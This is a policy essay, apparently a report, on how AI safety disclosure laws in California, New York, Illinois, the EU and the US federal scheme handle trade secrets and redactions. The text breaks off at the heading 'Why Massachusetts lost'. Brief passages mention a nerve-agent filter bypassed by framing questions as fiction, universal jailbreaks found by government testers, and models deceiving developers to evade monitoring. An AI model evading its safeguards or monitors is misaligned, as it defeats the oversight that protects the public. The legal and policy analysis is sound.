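# Designing mandatory AI safety disclosure that protects legitimate trade secrets

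## What a trade secret is and what AI developers are asked to reveal

Mandatory AI safety disclosure laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to report how those models could harm people and what the companies do to prevent it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted such laws. The American state laws apply to frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All of these laws let developers withhold some information, including trade secrets.

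A safety report detailed enough for an outsider to check will often contain information that a competitor would pay for, but removing all of that information may leave a report that no longer describes the danger. Regulators of chemicals, drugs and banks have faced the same conflict for decades, with mixed results.

### Why governments compel disclosure

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues that developers know the most about what their models can do and what risks they carry, and that policy suffers when developers keep this information to themselves. The state's frontier AI statute, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), cites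 the report in its findings.

Their evidence is mostly historical and comes from the tobacco and oil industries, where the people who knew most about a hazard had the strongest reason to keep quiet about it. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Much of the truth came out through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Oil companies modelled global warming with fair accuracy but told the public that the science was speculative.

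The argument for compulsory disclosure rests on the gap between what AI developers know and what others can find out. It doesn't depend on bad motives, and Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. Some people who commented on the draft fairly objected to the tobacco analogy because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing, which tobacco companies never did. But voluntary publication had still left a large gap. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on how much they make public, the average for risk mitigations was 31%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers still know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those used only internally. It also accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify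 withholding this information.

Bommasani and colleagues think developers could close much of this gap by publishing what their competitors already know, since they would lose almost nothing by doing so. This is probably right, but it does not address the harder case of information that competitors do not know and the public has reason to want.

### The legal test for a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent holder, who publishes an invention in return for a temporary monopoly, the owner of a trade secret gets only a right to sue people who obtain it by theft, bribery, breach of confidence or similar means. A rival may legally work out the same information independently or by buying the product and taking it apart. Publication ends the secret permanently, because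 a court cannot undo what competitors have learned.

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), as amended by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, defines a trade secret under federal law as any type of business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, divides this definition into three questions: whether the information is secret, whether the owner guarded it, and whether its value comes from being secret.

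The 2016 act requires a trade secret to be unknown to people who could make money from the information, whereas the old text required only that it be unknown to "the public". So a technique that every leading AI company uses is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

State law mostly follows the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute that a national conference of state law commissioners approved in 1979 and amended in 1985. Its definition of a trade secret is close to the federal one. The drafters' official comment, available from the World Intellectual Property Organization, is more helpful in hard cases than the statute itself. Under the comment, reasonable efforts to maintain secrecy include telling employees that a secret exists and limiting access to those who need it, and courts do not demand extreme or very expensive precautions. Controlled disclosure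 to employees and licensees leaves the secret intact. By the same logic, a developer that gives a regulator an unredacted report should keep its secret as long as the regulator is bound to confidentiality.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets much the same conditions: the information must be secret within the circles that normally deal with such information, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive's explanatory recitals are looser about value, and information can count as commercially valuable if disclosing it would probably harm the owner's business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. That test is based on harm to the owner, whereas the American one is based on what somebody else could gain, so the two can give different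 results for bad news about a product.

A company may still have to give a government information that meets either definition. Trade secret law mainly restricts competitors, employees and spies from taking a company's secrets. The directive expressly leaves in place any law that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest. American legislatures can also compel disclosure, within constitutional limits.

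### Four items put to the test

A training technique, such as a new way of rewarding a model for sound reasoning, can be a trade secret. The federal definition explicitly includes methods and techniques, and a competitor who learned this one could save months of experiments. It qualifies if the developer has not published it and limits which employees can see it. Even without a leak, it can lose that status if the main competitors each discover it independently.

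A data mixture is the proportion in which a developer combines web pages, books, computer code and other material for training. Everyone in the field is familiar with these kinds of material, but the combination can still qualify as a trade secret, because American law protects compilations and the directive protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components. A law could therefore require a developer to name its kinds of sources without making it reveal the secret combination.

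It is harder to decide whether a dangerous-capability test score is a trade secret. Suppose a developer finds that its model answers 60% of the questions on a test of practical virology, a sign that it might help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor can't build anything with that number. After release, outsiders can often run a similar test, which makes the score at least partly ascertainable by proper means. However, developers sometimes test versions with the safeguards switched off, and outsiders rarely get access to those. The trade secret claim is stronger before release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that details about internal models can alert competitors to a new training run well before the product appears.

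A developer might also argue that a rival could win customers by advertising the bad score, and that this is economic value from "disclosure or use" within the American wording. If courts accepted that, any product defect could be a trade secret as long as its maker hid it well. The argument is stronger under the European recital, since a bad score plainly can harm the developer's business. But under the same recital there must be a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and an interest in keeping customers unaware of a danger is unlikely to qualify.

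The last item is a record of a safeguard failing, such as a log showing that a filter meant to block questions about nerve agents let some through when the user framed them as fiction. Such a record can be a trade secret, because the Uniform Act's official comment includes information with value "from a negative viewpoint", such as long and expensive research proving that a certain process will not work. An engineer's analysis of why this filter design failed could save a competitor from repeating the mistake, so it may well qualify. The fact that the filter failed, and how often, is much less useful to a competitor. The exact wording that got past the filter is dangerous for reasons that have little to do with competition. One page of the log can contain all three, and a developer that marks the whole page as a trade secret is claiming too much.

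### Hazard information and method information

The four items suggest a distinction between hazard information and method information, which a drafter can apply more easily than the trade secret test. Hazard information covers what a product can do to people and how well its safeguards work, such as test results and incidents. Method information covers how a company makes the product, such as a recipe, a training technique or a data mixture. Trade secret claims are generally strong for methods and weak for hazards, while the public needs to know about hazards more than methods. In the tobacco case, for example, smokers needed to know about lung cancer, and they could learn about it without any manufacturer revealing its blend.

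Cofone and Strandburg (2026) take a similar position in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They argue that the owner of software that makes decisions about people, such as loan applicants, can publish its error rates without exposing trade secrets. A suspicious pattern of errors would then oblige the owner to explain the errors and perhaps to reveal more. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model would be the rate at which its safeguards fail.

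The distinction is sometimes unclear, more often for frontier AI than for cigarettes. A test result can give clues about a method. If an unreleased model suddenly gets much better at finding software flaws while its developer's computing budget has barely changed, competitors can infer that a new training approach has worked, and roughly when. Charnock and colleagues give a related example, the share of computing power that a developer devotes to its internal models. Outsiders can use that figure to judge how fast AI is taking over AI research, which is relevant to risk, but competitors can use it to infer the developer's research strategy. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting normalised or summary figures, and allowing a short delay before a developer says publicly which family an internal model belongs to.

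Information about how a company uses its own models is also both relevant to safety and commercially sensitive. For example, if human experts review only a small proportion of changes to the training process, that figure is a warning sign about oversight, but the details behind it describe a proprietary workflow.

Safeguards are the hardest case because their design can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging safety. A monitoring system that flags dangerous model outputs may have cost a great deal to engineer, but a reviewer may be unable to judge from a summary how well it prevents harm. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests. The testers found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds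 of request, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their defences in ways that a published success rate would not have made possible.

### Cybersecurity, public safety and national security

SB 53 lets developers redact documents to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security as well as trade secrets, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. The trade secret test can't be used to assess redactions made on the other three grounds, because they don't depend on whether a competitor would profit from the information.

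A passage should count as a cybersecurity concern if it would help someone break into the developer's systems, steal the model or get around a safeguard, and the weakness is still open. A description of a flaw may therefore stop qualifying once the flaw is repaired. The public safety concern is that a report could itself teach misuse. An evaluation of biological risk, for example, might print the model's best answers, which could be dangerous even if every competitor already had them. The test is how much the passage would add to what a malicious reader can already find, and the answer may stay the same for decades. Whether a passage threatens national security depends on the capabilities and intentions of other states. A developer can raise the concern but seldom knows enough to settle it, so a government body should decide.

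A developer that can cite all four grounds at once, without saying which covers which passage, escapes all of these tests.

Security engineers have long objected to the cybersecurity ground. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the whole system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace how this became the standard view in computer security. They concede that hiding a design helps a little, since an attacker must first work out what the design is. But they object to obscurity as the main defence, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, secrecy breeds false confidence, and other engineers never learn to avoid the mistake. Security engineers usually compromise through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the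 developer privately and publishes it after a delay for repairs.

Bommasani and colleagues apply the argument to AI and conclude that obscurity "will not work". That seems too categorical. A cipher depends on a secret key that its users can change quickly, but a filter that has learned from examples has no such key. Coordinated disclosure also assumes that a flaw can be repaired, but developers often cannot fully block a jailbreak, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves note that a jailbreak that works on one model can work on many others. The argument also does not apply to instructions for making a pathogen, which do not become safer as more people study them.

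The value of scrutiny does carry over, but scrutiny need not be public. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. He could do this because Anthropic gave him access. The obscurity argument is therefore a strong reason to show safeguards to capable outsiders, but a weaker reason to publish the safeguards' designs.

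### Leakage and concealment

A disclosure regime can fail through leakage, when real secrets reach competitors or attackers, or through concealment, when a developer uses a secrecy claim to hide a hazard. A company that loses a secret will usually notice eventually and complain, while concealment may have no identifiable victim for years. Legislators and officials will therefore probably be pressed mostly for more secrecy, regardless of which failure does more harm.

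Concealment is also hard to prove from outside. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that most firms assert trade secrecy even for information that may not qualify, and that nobody can tell whether it does without some disclosure, which might itself destroy the secret. Developers can also have mixed motives, and a redaction would look the same whichever motive was behind it. Charnock and colleagues list, among a developer's reasons for reticence about internal models, the exposure of proprietary workflows and the public or regulatory attention that would follow if people learned how little human oversight those models had.

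The obvious ways to prevent either the loss of trade secrets or the concealment of hazards tend to make the other more likely. If a developer can redact whatever it claims is a trade secret, few secrets will leak, but it can also hide evidence of hazards. If the law requires publication unless the developer proves its claim in advance, hazards are harder to hide, but every wrong ruling against a developer permanently destroys a secret. A developer that expects its test results to be published may also run fewer tests or report them less frankly. Sending full reports to a regulator in confidence avoids some of these problems, but a single breach could then expose several companies' secrets, and officials who face punishment for leaks may hesitate to warn the public about dangers described in the reports.

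Freedom of information law can also expose reports that developers file in confidence. It lets members of the public, including competitors and journalists, request the records a government body holds, and the body must release them unless an exemption applies. California exempted the incident reports that developers file under SB 53 from its Public Records Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The exemption covers whole reports, so it prevents competitors from using a records request to obtain a training technique mentioned in one, but it also prevents the public from obtaining the account of what went wrong that way.

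## What current AI laws require and what they let developers withhold

SB 53 requires four kinds of document. Every frontier developer must file incident reports with the state and publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework and send the state regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. State officials read the incident reports and risk summaries in confidence. Developers may redact the documents they publish, and nobody in the state government automatically receives the unredacted versions.

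New York and Illinois have copied California's redaction clause almost word for word. In the European Union, the regulator receives the full report and the public receives a summary. The US federal government runs a voluntary testing scheme and refuses to publish the scheme's rules.

### What developers publish in California

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a crime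 such as murder or theft if a human did it.

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics. These include how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine a model's behaviour) and how it handles models that get around oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

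SB 53 doesn't set a standard for what a framework should contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that developers need only explain whether and how they manage the risk. But a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. Because precise promises are easier to break, the penalty gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

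A smaller frontier developer's transparency report gives mainly basic facts about the product, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that developers often publish with a new model.

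The word "summaries" may let developers withhold more than the redaction clause does. In the earlier virology example, the developer could write that the model stayed below its danger threshold and leave out the score, the name of the test and whether the safeguards were switched on. Because it would have redacted nothing, the clause would not require it to explain the omissions or keep the fuller version. Counting the redactions in published reports would understate how much developers hold back. The main limit on such omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

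### What California officials receive in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the change to confidential summaries among the amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The statute gives it no express power to request the assessment behind a summary.

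Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report is short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer can meet these requirements while revealing little that a competitor could use and little about why the incident happened.

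The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a Californian company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft unless it led to someone being hurt. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

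The office and the state Attorney General can pass incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. Because there are few frontier developers, even an anonymous account of an unusual incident could identify the company, so the office may leave out much of the detail.

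The exemption from the Public Records Act covers internal-use summaries and employees' reports as well as incident reports. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such a limit on public access. The Legislature said that releasing these records could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and didn't mention trade secrets. That justification weakens once the response is over, but the exemption has no end date.

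### The redaction clause

Section 22757.12(f) lets a frontier developer redact information when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A useful description of a redaction might explain that the developer removed two sentences giving the settings of a filter for questions about nerve agents, because publishing them would help people evade the filter. The statute doesn't make clear whether a vague description, such as "security and commercial reasons" beside half a page of redacted text, is enough. It also requires a description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer can argue that even describing the missing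 passage would reveal too much.

SB 53 defines neither "necessary" nor "trade secret". The developer decides what to redact, no official has to approve the redaction before publication, and the public has no procedure for contesting it. Redactions have no expiry date, so a developer that redacts a software flaw while fixing it has no express duty to restore the passage afterwards.

### Who can demand the unredacted copy

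No clause in SB 53 lets a state body demand the unredacted copy of a published document, but the Attorney General could probably still obtain one. California's Government Code gives the heads of state departments a general power to investigate and subpoena documents, which the Attorney General uses to investigate companies. If the state sues a developer, the court can also order the developer to produce the copy under terms that keep it from competitors. The rule that developers keep unredacted copies for five years would make little sense if nobody could ever ask for them.

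An Attorney General with limited staff will probably use these powers only after something has aroused suspicion, and a well-placed redaction can remove the information that would have aroused it. A subpoena can settle a dispute about one document, but it doesn't replace routinely reading all of them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more broadly that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

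It is also uncertain whether SB 53 penalises false secrecy claims. The law penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. A dishonest justification for redactions might also break the ban on misleading statements. Either violation would carry a maximum penalty of $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

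SB 53's list of penalties doesn't cover failure to keep the unredacted copy, so a developer might face no penalty under the law for destroying it. The penalties also apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the chapter sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York gave officials access and then took it away

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, would have required a developer to publish its safety protocol "with appropriate redactions". On request, the developer would also have had to show the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division a fuller version, redacted only where federal law required it.

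The first version also had stronger record-keeping rules. It required developers to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years, and to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. An investigator could then have checked whether a published claim matched the evidence.

In 2026 the legislature replaced this text with one modelled on SB 53. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), has a redaction clause that follows California's, and it omits both the state's right to see the fuller text and the clause about repeatable tests. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost $1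 million, down from $10 million, and a later one $3 million, down from $30 million.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's requires only a description of the developer's approach, although Morrison Foerster describe the two states' framework requirements as identical. The words "in detail" could help an official challenge a vague framework. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), developers must report incidents within 72 hours and need the state's agreement to use a different schedule for their internal-use summaries.

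New York also handles overlap with federal rules more carefully than California does. Both states may accept a federal incident-reporting regime in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that reports under the federal regime instead of New York's must send copies of its reports to the state when it files them. California has no such requirement, so it could accept a federal regime and then stop receiving reports.

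The greatest difference is that New York has a regulator that can write rules. The amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance supervisor. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office may consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". The redaction clause applies only when a developer "publishes" a document to comply with the transparency section. A framework sent privately under a new rule would not be published, so the office could plausibly require the full text. Developers would probably respond that the legislature had just removed the right to see it.

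### Illinois

Section 10(g) of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) has the same redaction clause, with the same grounds and five-year retention rule. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts a year later. Transparency summaries must be machine-readable, which will make it easier for outsiders to compare developers' claims.

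From 2028 independent auditors will have access to the unredacted versions of what large developers publish. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the auditor's report, but under section 10(d) they get it with the developer's redactions. This is not entirely consistent with another clause, which exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom of information requests. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain a full copy sometimes, but gave them no way to demand one.

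The penalties are the same as in the final version of New York's law, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Both laws also bar private lawsuits, so a researcher who thinks a redaction is unjustified can complain to the state but can't ask a judge for a ruling under either act.

### The European Union gives the regulator the full report

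The EU AI Act covers more models than the American state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must assess and reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary.

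Because some of this material may contain trade secrets, Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. They may request only the data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and carry out their duties, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. The exceptions to this protection come from the trade secrets directive and include one for people who reveal misconduct to protect the public interest. Officials must therefore protect the trade secrets they receive under the act, whereas the American state laws let developers withhold such passages from officials.

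The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. By the time they release a model in the EU, they normally also submit a report on its risks and safeguards, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries of both documents if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. European officials therefore see more than Californian officials do, but the European public has a weaker right to a published framework than Californians have.

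The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act, and the Commission's powers still apply to it.

Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026, but developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Offences include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, far more than any American state can impose for a single violation. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk AI systems and,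 as proposed, kept the basic reporting duties for frontier models.

The European arrangement relies heavily on the AI Office. If its staff read a report carelessly or accept a weak explanation, people outside will struggle to notice. The public can request documents under the EU's general access law, but institutions can withhold them to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's exemption for incident reports has no such public interest test.

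### The federal government withholds its own rules

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that created a voluntary framework for the government to access certain advanced models before release. Mondaq attributes the policy change to models that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities at scale, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework should set the confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property rules for government access to a model, which can last up to 30 days before release. It should also name the "trusted partners" that get early access. These terms would help anyone drafting a disclosure law, because they deal with how officials can examine an unreleased model without leaking its developer's secrets.

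The administration showed the framework to a group of technology companies but had no plans to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The executive order classifies the benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and the threshold at which a model falls within the scheme, but Axios notes that it does not classify the framework itself.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on August 7 under the federal Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) named the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department as defendants. Besides objecting to the secrecy, the group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release models,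 and which customers get them, without legal authority or oversight by Congress.

On October 30 the government withheld all 30 AI framework records, totalling 60 pages, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index, which identifies each withheld record without revealing its contents.

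The index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for this document. Exemption 1 covers national security. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The government withheld a draft executive order, also seven pages long, under Exemption 5 alone.

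The other 28 records were emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. For these, the government cited Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, on the grounds that the names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. It also cited Exemptions 1 and 3.

The government did not cite Exemption 4 for the framework itself, so it is not claiming that the seven pages contain any company's confidential commercial information. Its use of Exemption 5 looks open to challenge, because the protection for internal deliberations normally covers discussion before a decision, and the framework was a finished policy that companies had already seen. The protection for presidential communications may cover more. The national security claim is harder to assess from outside. Some passages could show an adversary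 what the government tests for, but it is less obvious why the rules on nondisclosure or insider risk would.

The customer lists are a better example of a real commercial secret, because a competitor could use them. But once the government clears some of a developer's customers for early access to a powerful model, their names also show how the government is using its influence. It could have released the number of partners or their sectors, which would probably reveal little about any one company's business.

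The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Semafor reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have also asked for publication.

The secrecy could also affect state disclosure. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If developers join the federal scheme under a contract that forbids them to discuss test results, they could argue that they need not publish those results in California. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether developers can make that argument.

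### Early experience with SB 53

The best-known allegation under SB 53 was based on published documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and argued that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

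The group could make this accusation because it had both OpenAI's commitment and its description of the model. If OpenAI had redacted either, outsiders could not have compared them. The case also supports the concern about vague drafting, since OpenAI's defence depended on an ambiguous sentence.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about SB 53 than Americans for Responsible Innovation is. They describe the law as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check those claims. They accept that California still needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state must decide early how detailed frameworks should be.

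SB 53 aims to "trust but verify", but its text gives officials limited means to verify what developers disclose. Officials can check a public framework against a public transparency report, but they have no routine way to check either against the passages a developer has removed or the tests it has summarised. SB 53 also gives no agency general power to set rules on how detailed a framework must be, so California will have to rely on guidance, enforcement or new legislation. New York's office can consider new reporting rules. One of the report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, so the report's recommendations may have some influence there.

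The table compares the rules for redacted or withheld text as they stand in December 2026, including provisions that have not yet taken effect.

| Regime | Who redacts | Who checks | Who holds the full text | What a false claim costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can investigate | Developer, for five years | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
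| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Nobody routinely; the new office may consider further reporting rules | Developer, for five years | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers only |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 (frameworks and audits from 2028) | Developer | Independent auditor | Developer, for five years; the auditor has access | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers only |
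| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer, in the public summary | AI Office | Developer and AI Office, if the developer signed the code; otherwise the Commission can request it | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |
| US federal voluntary framework | Government, which has withheld the whole text | Federal court, in the Protect Democracy suit | Government; participating companies have seen the framework | No published penalty for developers |

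## Establishing the power to compel disclosure

The redaction clauses in the American state laws weaken disclosure, but they also help those laws survive in court. A developer that is allowed to remove its trade secrets before publishing a report can hardly argue that the state has taken them. A legislature that wants to compel more disclosure faces two constitutional limits. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids governments to take private property for public use without "just compensation", and trade secrets can be property. The First Amendment protects free speech, including some freedom to stay silent.

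### What the government had promised Monsanto

The U.S. Supreme Court set the main rules on trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Before selling a pesticide, a manufacturer must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on the pesticide's effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data and guarded it closely. It objected that Congress had allowed EPA to release much of the data to the public and to rely on the data when a competitor applied to register a similar product.

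The Court held that the data were property to the extent that they were trade secrets under the law of Missouri, Monsanto's home state. Safety results, like formulas, could therefore be property. EPA argued that the federal pesticide statute overrode any state property rights. The Court replied that the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality" if Congress could do that.

A government can reduce the value of property without taking it in the constitutional sense. Courts usually weigh the character of the government's action, its economic effect, and whether it upsets "reasonable investment-backed expectations", which are those an owner could sensibly rely on when spending money. In Monsanto's case, these expectations were decisive. What the company could reasonably expect depended on when it submitted each set of data, because Congress changed the rules in 1972 and 1978.

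Before October 22, 1972, the statute barred officials from revealing formulas but did not address safety data. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, punished federal employees who disclosed trade secrets without legal authority. The Court held that the Act was not a promise of confidentiality, since Congress could authorise disclosure later, and a company in such a controversial industry should have anticipated this. EPA could therefore publish the early data without paying compensation. Justice O'Connor disagreed and thought publication would be a taking. Her view has some force, because the department then running the scheme did not publish safety data in practice, and companies could reasonably have relied on that.

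Between October 22, 1972, and September 30, 1978, a company filing data with EPA could mark them as trade secrets. If EPA agreed, the statute barred it from publishing the data or using them for a competitor's application without the company's consent. The Court called this an "explicit governmental guarantee". If EPA published the data under the later, looser rules, it would be taking property and the government would owe compensation.

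From October 1, 1978, the statute expressly allowed EPA to disclose most safety data, so Monsanto knew the terms and could decide whether an American registration was worth accepting them. The Court pointed out that the company could keep its data secret by selling a product only abroad. There is no taking when a company submits data on known terms in return for a valuable registration and those terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

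So EPA could publish a study without paying Monsanto if the company had filed it in 1971 or 1979, but might have to pay if Monsanto had filed it in 1975. Poor drafting also restricted disclosure in the middle period more than Congress probably intended. The 1972 amendments protected "trade secrets or commercial or financial information" but did not define those words. EPA thought they covered mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Manufacturers sued, and several courts applied the general legal definition of a trade secret, which could include safety data. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, EPA then could not release much of the evidence on which it had approved pesticides. SB 53 also leaves "trade secret" undefined, so a Californian developer could argue that its dangerous-capability test scores are trade secrets.

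Even for the 1972–1978 data, the Court refused to stop EPA from publishing. A court will not block a taking in advance if the company can sue the federal government for compensation afterward, as it normally can. Officials are therefore free to publish, but the government is exposed to a claim for the secret's lost market value, which could be enormous for a leading AI training technique.

The trial judge thought the public gained nothing from seeing the data, since EPA had already approved the product and its label. The Supreme Court answered that Congress should decide how much disclosure the public needs. It added that publication provides a check on EPA's decisions and lets people judge risks specific to their own use of a pesticide. This reasoning is even stronger for frontier models, which no American agency has to approve before release.

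### Why Massachusetts lost

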